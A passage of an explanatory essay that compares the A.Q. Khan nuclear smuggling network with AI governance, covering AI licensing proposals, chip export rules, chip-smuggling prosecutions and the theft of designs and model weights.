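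A 2015 agreement with the United States and other powers restricted Iran's nuclear programme. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and in 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60%. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. Inspectors estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks began. That stock contained roughly 264 kg of U-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity, although Iran would normally have to enrich the uranium further to make a weapon. In the months after the attacks, inspectors could not verify where the material was.

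Montgomery calls the overall effect of the centrifuge's spread a success for non-proliferation, and Iran is the hardest case for that view. Its programme began with Khan's drawings and second-hand parts and ended up with enough material for several bombs if Iran enriched it further, and two countries went to war partly over it. But 38 years after its first purchase, Iran still had no known weapon, although an American intelligence estimate that Kroenig cited had suggested it might be able to make one as early as 2009.

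Iran's slow start may have had causes other than the P-1. By its own account, Iran had only three researchers working on centrifuges until 1993, so it may not have been trying very hard. Sanctions, sabotage and negotiations all later slowed the programme. Kemp thinks Iran's engineers could have developed a simple centrifuge by themselves. If so, Khan's sales shaped the programme but were not necessary for it.

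### North Korea

North Korea seems to have used its purchases best. It based its programme on the P-2 centrifuge, which Montgomery considers a better choice than the machine Iran and Libya started with, and it was probably making the parts itself by 2009. In November 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a hall at its Yongbyon nuclear site that it said contained 2,000 centrifuges. The visitors saw the machines but could not check whether they were enriching uranium.

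Analysts have since identified a probable second plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang, partly from the heat it gave off. In June 2025 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said a new building at Yongbyon resembled the one at Kangson. His inspectors have not been in North Korea since 2009, so they rely mainly on satellite images, and nobody outside the country can say with confidence how many centrifuges it runs.

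The device North Korea tested in 2006 used plutonium from its own reactor, so Khan did not give the country its first bomb. Montgomery accepts that enrichment has added to its stockpile since then. This is a large exception to his argument, since a state with dozens of weapons is much more dangerous than one with a few. He replies that the purchases at least gave a warning. North Korea had ordered aluminium tubes in distinctive sizes, and samples it later gave the United States carried traces of highly enriched uranium. He thinks governments could have constrained the programme if they had handled this evidence better.

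### Why the dispute is hard to settle

Nobody can rerun Iran's history without the 1987 sale, so researchers have to compare Iran with other countries, which differ in ways that affect the result. As Montgomery notes, the states that ask for help are often the ones least able to use it, which would make assistance look less useful than it is. But asking for help can be a sign of determination, and a determined state is more likely to get the bomb anyway, which would make assistance look more useful. Kroenig's matching can correct for differences in wealth or rivalry, which he measured, but not for how much a leader wanted a weapon, which no data set records.

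The scholars also measure different outcomes. Kroenig counts states that acquired a bomb by 2000, while Kemp's figure of two years is for developing a centrifuge. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% does not count as success by Kroenig's measure, while by Kemp's, Iran had succeeded long before it reached that level.

The evidence on the three buyers suggests that the network's goods were most useful to a state that could copy and improve them, as North Korea did and Iran eventually did, and were of little use to Libya. Libya is the best-documented case, but judging the danger from it alone is therefore misleading.

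### What each view means for controls

If Kroenig is right, governments should try hard to stop sensitive transfers. But the suppliers in his three successful cases were governments, and their own licensing and export rules could not restrain them. Other governments would have to put pressure on such suppliers.

Because the buyers relied on a few hubs such as Pakistan, Montgomery also recommended concentrating on those states, and combining diplomatic and economic benefits with credible threats instead of trying to change regimes. He considered export controls useful even when some goods get through, because each attempt to evade them can reveal a buyer.

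Kemp would rely less on controls of any kind. In his interview with MIT News, he recommended reducing the security threats that lead states to want nuclear weapons, and making a leader who seeks them an outcast instead of a hero. He pointed out that most countries able to build a bomb have chosen not to, probably because they value their economic and security ties more. This approach is least likely to work on a government like North Korea's, which has few such ties to lose.

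Braut-Hegghammer's work suggests that a badly run state may undermine its own nuclear program, so intelligence services and export officials should worry more about buyers with competent institutions. They would need to judge that competence correctly, which American analysts failed to do with Libya.

This dispute leaves domestic licensing with a smaller role than its supporters or critics might expect. Better security at Almelo could have kept a difficult but valuable design from Pakistan, and through Pakistan from North Korea. But if Kemp is right, it would not have kept centrifuges from any state with competent engineers and the will to build them.

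Lawful trade can also contribute to proliferation. *Spreading Temptation*, a study of more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, found that states receiving peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. *Supply to Deny* objects that such findings overlook how suppliers have also helped to prevent proliferation. If the first study is even partly right, some of the harm came from exports that governments had approved, and stopping smugglers would not have prevented it.

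## What an AI licence would require and whom it would reach

By the standard of nuclear law, an AI licence would be a government's prior permission for a named party to train, hold or release an AI model. The government could enforce conditions on the licence or withdraw it. Many rules that people call AI licensing are weaker than this. As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union licenses AI models in this sense, so in both places the Khan argument is about a law that does not exist yet.

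Developers train a model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. This produces the model weights, a file of numbers that lets anyone with a copy run the model on suitable hardware. A licence to hold weights would resemble a licence to hold enriched uranium. A developer can release a model as an online service and keep the weights, or release it as an "open-weight" model by publishing the weights for anyone to download.

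### How to tell a licence from a weaker rule

A company that needs a licence must wait for the government's approval before going ahead. Under a registration rule, it can go ahead once it has sent in the required information, even if the government does not reply. A reporting rule requires it to tell the government about certain events, such as accidents. An audit brings in an outside examiner, who may have no power to stop anything. Voluntary commitments are not legally binding.

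*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), an article in the George Washington Law Review, defines licensing more loosely, as any rule that makes developers meet certain criteria before they act. It also notes that a registration law may ban unregistered models. Such a ban resembles licensing, but a regulator that must accept every complete form cannot refuse an applicant it considers dangerous.

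### Proposals since 2023

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences, as Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* quotes him. Microsoft also proposed licensing in its blueprint for regulation, both for large models and for the data centres that host them.

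In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues from universities, policy institutes and AI companies published *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper called for safety standards for the most capable models, known as frontier models, and treated licensing as one possible way to enforce them. That September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system under an independent body. Their framework said developers should "register" with this body, and the law review article lists the framework under both registration and licensing. Congress did not enact the framework.

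In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2024) describes how a government could introduce licensing gradually. Companies would first notify the government before a very large training run. Later they would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Nuclear operators have to write safety cases too. The scheme would become licensing only in the final stage, when a regulator could refuse to allow the run and could separately refuse to allow the release of the finished model.

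Belfield would decide which companies to cover by the number of calculations they use in training, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. A threshold of this kind is easy to state in a law, but its level matters a good deal. He puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's main model in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is twice the threshold in the EU's AI Act and a fifth of the one in a 2023 American executive order that President Trump has since revoked.

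### The law in December 2026

| Measure | What it does | Is it a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the largest models notify the European Commission, assess risks and report serious incidents | No |
| California's SB 53 and 2026 auditing laws, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | Disclosure, incident reports and outside review, in different combinations | No |
| China's rules for public generative AI services | Security assessment and filing | In practice yes, for public release |
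| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies make voluntary commitments | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Audits, incident reports, and emergency orders to stop | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Bans the release of superintelligence and pauses advanced development until a new agency exists | No, a ban |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Outside evaluation, and a court order to halt a dangerous model | No |
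| National AI Charter Act (framework) | Charters for companies and approval of high-risk systems | Yes, if enacted |
| US remote-access rule, November 2026 | Permission to supply advanced chips for some foreign computing services | Yes, but for hardware |

China comes closest to licensing AI models. Under rules from 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator. The rules call this a filing, but in practice officials test the model and the company waits for their approval before launching. Much of the assessment concerns the text the model produces, including text about politics. The rules do not cover a company that trains a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so in effect they require a licence to release a model but not to train or hold one.

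The American state laws mainly govern what developers must disclose. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, called for public licensing of frontier AI, which it said the United States lacked, and dismissed the White House accord as voluntary and nonbinding.

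Several federal proposals would let the government stop a model without requiring developers to get permission first. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend a developer's work if the secretary finds that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A Senate draft would also let the government block models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Under both proposals the government would have to discover the danger, whereas a licence would require the developer to show that the model is safe.

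Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has privately sent members of Congress a draft bill that would give the government a much narrower power. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would need a federal judge's order to halt a model. It could ask for one only if it foresaw more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

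Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would create a full licensing system. Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would charter smaller ones. Companies would need fresh approval every ten years, and high-risk systems would need approval before release. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the proposal is a framework that has not been introduced as a bill, and that it does not define "AI company". Without that definition, it is unclear which companies would need a charter.

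Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, which makes new AI legislation more likely, though President Trump could veto it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Her version would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors, but it still would not require a licence.

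### Security conditions and stolen weights

A licence could hinder thieves who never apply for one, by requiring licensed companies to make their models harder to steal. RAND, an American research institute, has defined five levels of security for model weights. The third should stop most criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and the fifth is meant to withstand the most capable governments. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company had reached the third level. He suggested that companies aiming for the top two levels might need help from their country's intelligence services.

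The clearance rule at the Almelo enrichment plant failed to keep Khan out because nobody applied it to a contractor's employee. AI companies also depend on contractors and cloud providers, so a security condition in an AI licence would leave the same gap if it covered only the licensee's own staff and buildings.

Theft of a model would also be harder to detect than theft of uranium. Material accounts can show that uranium is missing, but a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. A regulator would have to rely on records of who opened the file and how much data left the building, and a skilled intruder may be able to alter those records.

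None of these protections matters once a developer publishes the weights. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare the two technologies. One of them warns that releasing a trained model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. Requiring a licence for release could let a government block publication, but only by developers within its reach. The United States included an export control on weights in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but the Commerce Department never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

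### Customer checks by sellers of chips and computing

Someone who wants to train a large model without a licence still needs thousands of advanced chips. Belfield would let companies accumulate these chips only if they submit to oversight. The nuclear counterpart is the American rule that a seller of radioactive material must check the buyer's licence. Belfield thinks chip controls could work better than nuclear export controls because AI chips have so few suppliers. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

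US export controls already require some customer checks. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies found they could rent time on the same chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of the chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to stop companies getting around its restrictions through what BIS (2026) called "remote computing arrangements". The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

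A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit applies anywhere in the world. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit also covers chips a data centre already has, so a centre that later takes on such a customer must get permission itself.

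The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equal to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that, so 750 chips would take about a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations. The rule therefore covers customers with far less computing power than they would need to train a frontier model quickly.

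The supplier must ask whether the data centre's customers have Chinese owners and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. A supplier like SCOPE, the Malaysian factory that made centrifuge parts, could therefore be liable if it had noticed strong signs of a forbidden use, even without proof.

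These checks are most likely to fail when a customer divides its business. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which assesses 20 technical controls, warns that a customer refused by one provider can spread its work over several providers or countries. If it could combine 750 chips at each of ten data centres, it would reach 10²⁵ calculations in about six weeks. This would still be illegal, because the American rule adds together centres that share a workload, but each provider would see only its own part. GAO exposed the same weakness when it ordered radioactive sources from separate sellers.

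Providers can also look for signs of AI training in power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that software using these signs has identified training with 95% accuracy. The software does worse when customers split a run between providers, and nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. A company with its own chips on its own premises has no provider to monitor it.

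The November rule also screens customers by the location of their headquarters. It does not require them to have permission to train a model, so an unlicensed American developer would pass. If AI licences existed, sellers could confirm each one with the regulator. The NRC considered the same check for smaller radioactive sources but dropped it on a tied vote.

BIS may lack the authority to regulate rented computing. It earlier advised that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It then supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it this authority, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts. Congress has not passed the bill, so a company could challenge the rule in court.

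### A public list of licensed developers

A regulator could also publish the names of licensed developers and the models they may train. An employee or supplier who came across a large training run could then check whether it was lawful. If the law made unlicensed training an offence, prosecutors would not have to prove that the developer intended harm. Prosecutors had this advantage against Gerhard Wisser under South Africa's authorisation law.

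A list is useful only if officials have something to compare it with. Belfield proposes that large data centres send auditors anonymised reports of how they use their chips. An auditor could also send a coded query to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that did not respond in time might be in use for an undeclared training run. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported.

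South Africa's law did not lead inspectors to the Tradefin workshop, and undeclared AI training might be even harder to recognise. A large data centre uses a lot of power and gives off heat, but Ansari notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and that there is no published false-alarm rate for such monitoring. Governments that set thresholds also rely on developers to report their own totals. Someone who has stolen a finished model can run it on far less hardware than was needed to train it, so a list of training sites would not help to find the thief.

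### Can a government enforce a licence?

In June 2023, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, argued against licensing AI in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Their first objection is that malicious developers can ignore the requirement and train models anyway. A government could monitor data centres, but as training gets cheaper it would have to monitor more and more of them, which would take unprecedented international cooperation.

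Kapoor and Narayanan used the example of Falcon, then one of the best open-weight language models. Its developers used 384 chips for 60 days to train it, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At rental prices of $1.44 to $4.10 an hour, that would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. Because large customers get discounts, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated less than $1 million, which many criminal groups could afford.

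Belfield replies that the models most worth licensing will cost far more. If the trend continued, the largest training run of 2030 would need tens of millions of H100-class chips and about 5 gigawatts of power, and companies would have to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. A government could find a project of that size without searching every server room. He accepts that his proposals would be much less convincing if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made such concentrations of chips unnecessary.

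Both sides can be right about cost, because the newest models keep getting more expensive while matching any given older model keeps getting cheaper. Kapoor and Narayanan cite image recognition, where the cost of training to the same standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months. At that pace, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in about eight and a half years. A licence can therefore only delay the spread of a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It would remain useful against dangers that come from whichever models are most advanced at the time, for as long as those models need huge data centres.

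Kapoor and Narayanan concede that licensing might gain a few years, but they don't think that is enough to justify it. Supporters can answer that governments could use the time to prepare defences. Governments would also need the time to build better controls. Ansari cites an estimate that chips that securely count their own calculations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. By then the few companies that now dominate chipmaking may have more competitors, which would make the controls harder to impose.

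A threshold can also miss the danger. The law review article observes that if a government restricted large open models, people seeking help with biological weapons could turn to smaller or proprietary ones. Belfield treats the number of calculations as a stand-in for risk and would prefer to regulate dangerous abilities directly, but a regulator cannot test for those until the model exists. It could test before release, but Carpenter and Ezell warn in *An FDA for AI?* that the approval system for new medicines would fit frontier AI badly if a government simply copied it.

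### Who would bear the burden

The other main objection is that licensing would hurt honest companies. Reason (2023) argues that large firms can afford the fees and the lawyers, and can influence the requirements to keep newcomers out. Kapoor and Narayanan add that concentration is itself a safety problem, because a flaw in one model affects every application built on it. They also expect licensed companies to dismiss outside critics as uninformed.

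The nuclear record gives this worry some support, since very few American reactors authorised after 1978 have started operating. Licensing was not the only cause, because weak demand and high construction costs also held the industry back.

Belfield would spare small developers by setting the threshold so high that only a few companies cross it, once or twice a year. He argues that compliance would cost those companies a small fraction of what they spend on training. This is a good way to protect small developers as long as the threshold rises with the size of the largest training runs. It does less to answer the complaint about influence, since a regulator with only a handful of licensees will depend on them for much of its information. Governments also have few AI experts of their own. Fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into public service in 2022, according to the law review article.

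American courts might limit a licensing law too. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that free-speech protections may cover some models or their outputs but would not rule out regulation. The government would have to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, because once a developer has one, the Constitution requires a fair procedure before officials can take it away.

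A licence could stifle competition and still be unenforceable if it delayed a law-abiding start-up but had no effect on a group that hid its work, as the Khan argument predicts. Raising the threshold would help the start-up, but it could also exempt the hidden group. Anthropic's proposal, for example, covers only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. A gang that had stolen a model would meet neither financial test. To reach it, a government would need a separate rule against holding such a model without permission, whatever the holder's size, and some way of finding the copy.

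## How AI chips and models spread outside a licence

AI can reach people whom no licence covers in several ways. A gang may obtain a stolen model, smugglers move chips across borders, employees copy their companies' designs, and some developers legally publish their models for anyone to download. Step 4 of the Khan argument is that AI resembles nuclear technology in the respects that let licensing govern utilities but not Khan. Of these routes, chip smuggling is the most like Khan's trade in centrifuge parts, and publishing models is the least like it.

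### The American rules on chip exports

The American chip rules work much like the controls on dual-use nuclear goods. Until November 2026 an exporter needed a Commerce Department licence to send a powerful enough chip to about 40 countries, or to any company anywhere with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another restricted country, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Iran, Libya and North Korea, Khan's three customers, among the restricted countries.

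The rules have changed direction more than once since January 2025, when the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have extended licensing to much of the world, with exemptions for certain allies and small orders from universities. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, called the rule "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

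A lesser-known rule from January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), covered companies that manufacture and package chips to other firms' designs. American rules presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. In November 2026 the government removed two of the ways to rebut that presumption when the chip's designer is in China or certain other countries, National Law Review reports. Malaysia's nuclear experts could not tell whether SCOPE's parts belonged in a centrifuge, and under a similar presumption that doubt would have counted against the factory.

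In December 2025 President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to selected Chinese customers. Each chip must pass through the United States for inspection and carries a 25% charge, while the newer Blackwell chips remain off limits, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Officials apparently hoped that selling the older chip would slow China's efforts to make its own. On the day of Trump's announcement, the Justice Department revealed Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into the smuggling of Nvidia chips, including H200s, to China, according to The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026).

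Nuclear controls rarely shift like this, because an old centrifuge stays dangerous. Urenco had abandoned the design that Khan stole, but a machine built from it can still enrich uranium for a weapon. An old AI chip still works, but its value depends on what rivals have. A government may decide after a few years that selling it does more good than harm, and such changes make it harder to persuade other countries to enforce the same controls.

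The November 2026 rule tightened the controls again. It covers rented computing and requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk of smuggling. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if the government receives the required monthly reports.

### How smugglers moved the chips

Tahir would have recognised most of the methods in the prosecutions of 2025 and 2026. In the Gatekeeper case, Haochun Hsu and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. They had falsified shipping papers and received more than $50 million from China, according to Real America's Voice's *DOJ announces arrests, charges against two Chinese men over alleged smuggling*. Prosecutors allege that people working for another man, Fanyue Gong, took Nvidia's labels off chips in American warehouses and replaced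 them with those of a fake company called SANDKYAN. The export papers then described the chips as generic computer parts. (Those for Libya's centrifuge parts had said "used machine parts".)

The largest case involves servers, the computers that hold the chips, from a manufacturer widely believed to be Super Micro Computer. Prosecutors say a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers and that they then went to China in unmarked boxes. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reported that Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to break the export rules and to other charges. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with Sun and the two others charged.

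According to the indictment, Sun also helped deceive a Commerce Department officer who came to inspect the servers in storage after the real ones had gone to China. Sun and another broker filled a warehouse with thousands of dummies and used a hair dryer to move the labels and serial-number stickers, and surveillance cameras recorded them doing it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. Inspections after delivery are supposed to catch what the paperwork misses, but inspectors have to test the goods as well as check their labels. Switching the servers on would have exposed the dummies. Nuclear inspectors, by comparison, can use instruments to check whether a cylinder holds enriched uranium.

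In another case, prosecutors say, Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers from a California company on behalf of a Thai firm and signed a certificate stating that none of them was going to China. In January 2024, before a compliance review, he asked the seller to add two associates to the emails. The seller replied that one associate's company was based in China, and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai firm was copied in, according to Townhall's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged in $170M Scheme* (2026). As far as the police reported, SCOPE's managers in Malaysia never raised such concerns with Tahir.

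The most recent of these arrests came on 1 October 2026, when the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced charges against the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* identifies him as Greg Lui of Earthmade Computer and says the alleged buyers included the Chinese government.

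| Case | Goods | Value | Route | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper (Hsu) | H100 and H200 chips | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | From the United States to China, Hong Kong and elsewhere | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| Super Micro servers | Servers with H100, H200 and B200 chips | About $2.5 billion in orders | Through Southeast Asia | Sun pleaded guilty; the case against co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw is pending; Ruei-Tsang Chang is a fugitive |
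| Thai orders | 750 servers, 600 of them restricted | About $170 million ordered, over $20 million paid | Through Thailand, as planned | Three people charged in March 2026 |
| Earthmade Computer | Servers with restricted chips | More than $300 million | Through Malaysia and Singapore | Lui arrested in October 2026 |

All the routes and values are the prosecutors' claims, except where a defendant has admitted them.

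Taiwan indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports of the newer B300 chip, so Maruccia was premature in declaring the smuggling effectively over after arrests in November 2025 (*Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*).

Conspiring to break American export law carries up to 20 years in prison, but courts may impose much shorter sentences. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips. This is only one case, but the sentence is comparable to those that Khan's associates received.

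### How many chips got through

Nobody counts smuggled AI chips at the border, so the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated the 2024 total from press reports and other public evidence. Its median estimate was 140,000 chips, in a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

The court cases allow a rough check on the median estimate of 140,000 chips. The Thai order comes to about $227,000 a server. Servers of this kind usually hold eight chips, so each chip cost about $28,000, and 140,000 would have cost about $4 billion. The four cases in the table total about $3.1 billion over roughly three years, or about $1 billion a year, and some of those goods may never have reached China. The median is therefore plausible if prosecutors have found about a quarter of the trade, but nobody knows the actual share.

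The bottom of the range looks less likely because prosecutors say that at least $510 million of the Super Micro servers went to China through one scheme between late April and mid-May 2025. That is about 18,000 chips at the Thai price, although the think tank studied the previous year.

Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found the smuggling "relatively small and insignificant". If one data centre held those 18,000 chips and ran them at 40% of capacity, it would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations in about 16 days and pass Belfield's total for GPT-4 in about a month. That makes the smuggled chips significant, but they would not let a buyer match leading developers, who now use much more computation than GPT-4 required.

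### Chips compared with centrifuge parts

Governments that want to control AI chips have a great advantage over those that pursued Khan, because so few companies can make the chips. Khan's network could take its drawings to an engineering firm outside Johannesburg or a factory in Shah Alam, but no such workshop can make an H200. TSMC in Taiwan produces most of the leading chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes. A restricted buyer therefore has to get chips that a known factory has already made, or wait for Chinese manufacturers to catch up.

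Lawful demand makes the controls harder to apply. An order for 10,000 P-2 centrifuges would be alarming whoever placed it, but 750 AI servers for Thailand could be for a bank, a university or a cloud company. However, Belfield and his colleagues estimated that the most advanced AI chips were fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so a government could watch them closely without disturbing the trade in ordinary electronics.

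Export regulators mostly do not track AI chips after they are sold. Ansari points out that the export rules depend on somebody verifying how a buyer uses the chips and detecting diversion through other countries, but provide no means to do either. Belfield proposes a registry of the most advanced chips, which could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The registry would record each transfer, auditors would check chips at random, and the last registered holder would be accountable for any missing chip. The NRC runs a similar system for larger radioactive sources. One Senate bill would ask the Commerce Department to track AI chips, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

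A registry would help most with chips that are still at their recorded locations. It could not locate a server that had disappeared into China, and chips leave no trace comparable to the enriched uranium on Libya's second-hand centrifuges.

Smuggled chips are also closer to usable than most of what Khan sold. Libya had thousands of centrifuge parts but could not complete the machines without rotors, whereas a server arrives ready to run. Nvidia argues that building a data centre from smuggled chips is extremely difficult, and says it refuses to support or repair them. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims to have found that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. If he is right, these companies managed to do so without Nvidia's support.

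However, those companies might have rented the chips abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that computing rented from other countries could make up a quarter of China's AI capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. For most of that time Chinese companies could rent it legally. The closest nuclear equivalent is a country that buys reactor fuel from a foreign enrichment plant instead of building its own. IAEA inspectors normally follow that fuel to the reactor, but nobody tracks a model that a customer trains on a rented machine and then copies home.

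Governments can also be slow to act on what they know, as they were with Khan. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025, but by November 2026 the department had not added it to the government's trade blacklist. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, ETV Bharat reported. Washington similarly had to weigh Khan's exports against its need for Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

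### Stolen designs and stolen weights

The best-documented theft of AI secrets resembles Khan's copying at Almelo. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files in 2022 and 2023 while secretly working with technology companies in China, including one he had founded. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. He pasted the text into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google did not discover this until late 2023. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

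Ding had permission to be in the building, unlike Khan on his early visits to the enrichment plant, but the two men took similar things. A chip design is little use without a factory to make the chip, and software for a supercomputer needs a supercomputer. Ding's companies would have had to spend heavily and hire skilled engineers before gaining anything from the files.

In February 2023 Meta began sharing the weights of its LLaMA models with researchers who applied and accepted its conditions, in effect a private licence. About a week later someone posted the files online, and people Meta had never approved were soon running the models on their own computers.

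Larger models need better equipment, but a single server can be enough. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the eight in a typical server can hold the whole model. A thief could buy that server for a few hundred thousand dollars or rent it by the hour, whereas Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges and still did not have a working enrichment plant.

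The thief would also need software that fits the model's design, which the developer may never have published. A single server can handle only so many requests at once, so running thousands of copies or serving millions of customers would take a data centre. The thief would still lack the people who know how to build the next model.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a paper on how inspectors could enforce a research ban, gives some idea of how scarce that skill is. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. He estimates that roughly tens of thousands of people worldwide have relevant skills. He cites a finding that about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power than eight H100s to develop. A secret group could easily hide that many chips.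 But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so staying at the frontier still takes a lot of computing power, which is easier to detect.

This fits Montgomery's account of why Khan's customers made such slow progress. He divides the spread of a technology into four stages, in which people gain access to it, learn to produce or use it, fit it into their existing systems, and face other people's efforts to contain it. Libya gained access but got stuck at the second stage. Montgomery expects digital technologies to face the same barriers, but he was writing about AI as a tool for spreading or detecting nuclear weapons and did not consider stolen models. Someone who copies a model can use it almost at once. An army might take years to build it into its planning, but a fraudster hardly needs to integrate it with anything.

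AI could also supply some of the missing skill. A Libyan technician could not learn from Khan's drawings why a part had certain dimensions, but a capable model can write software and help its new owner fix problems. Scher notes that AI systems are trivially easy to copy and expects them to do a large share of AI research within several years. If they do, stealing a model could be more like hiring Urenco's engineers than copying their papers. Today, a thief would still need people who could judge the model's advice.

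### Models that developers publish

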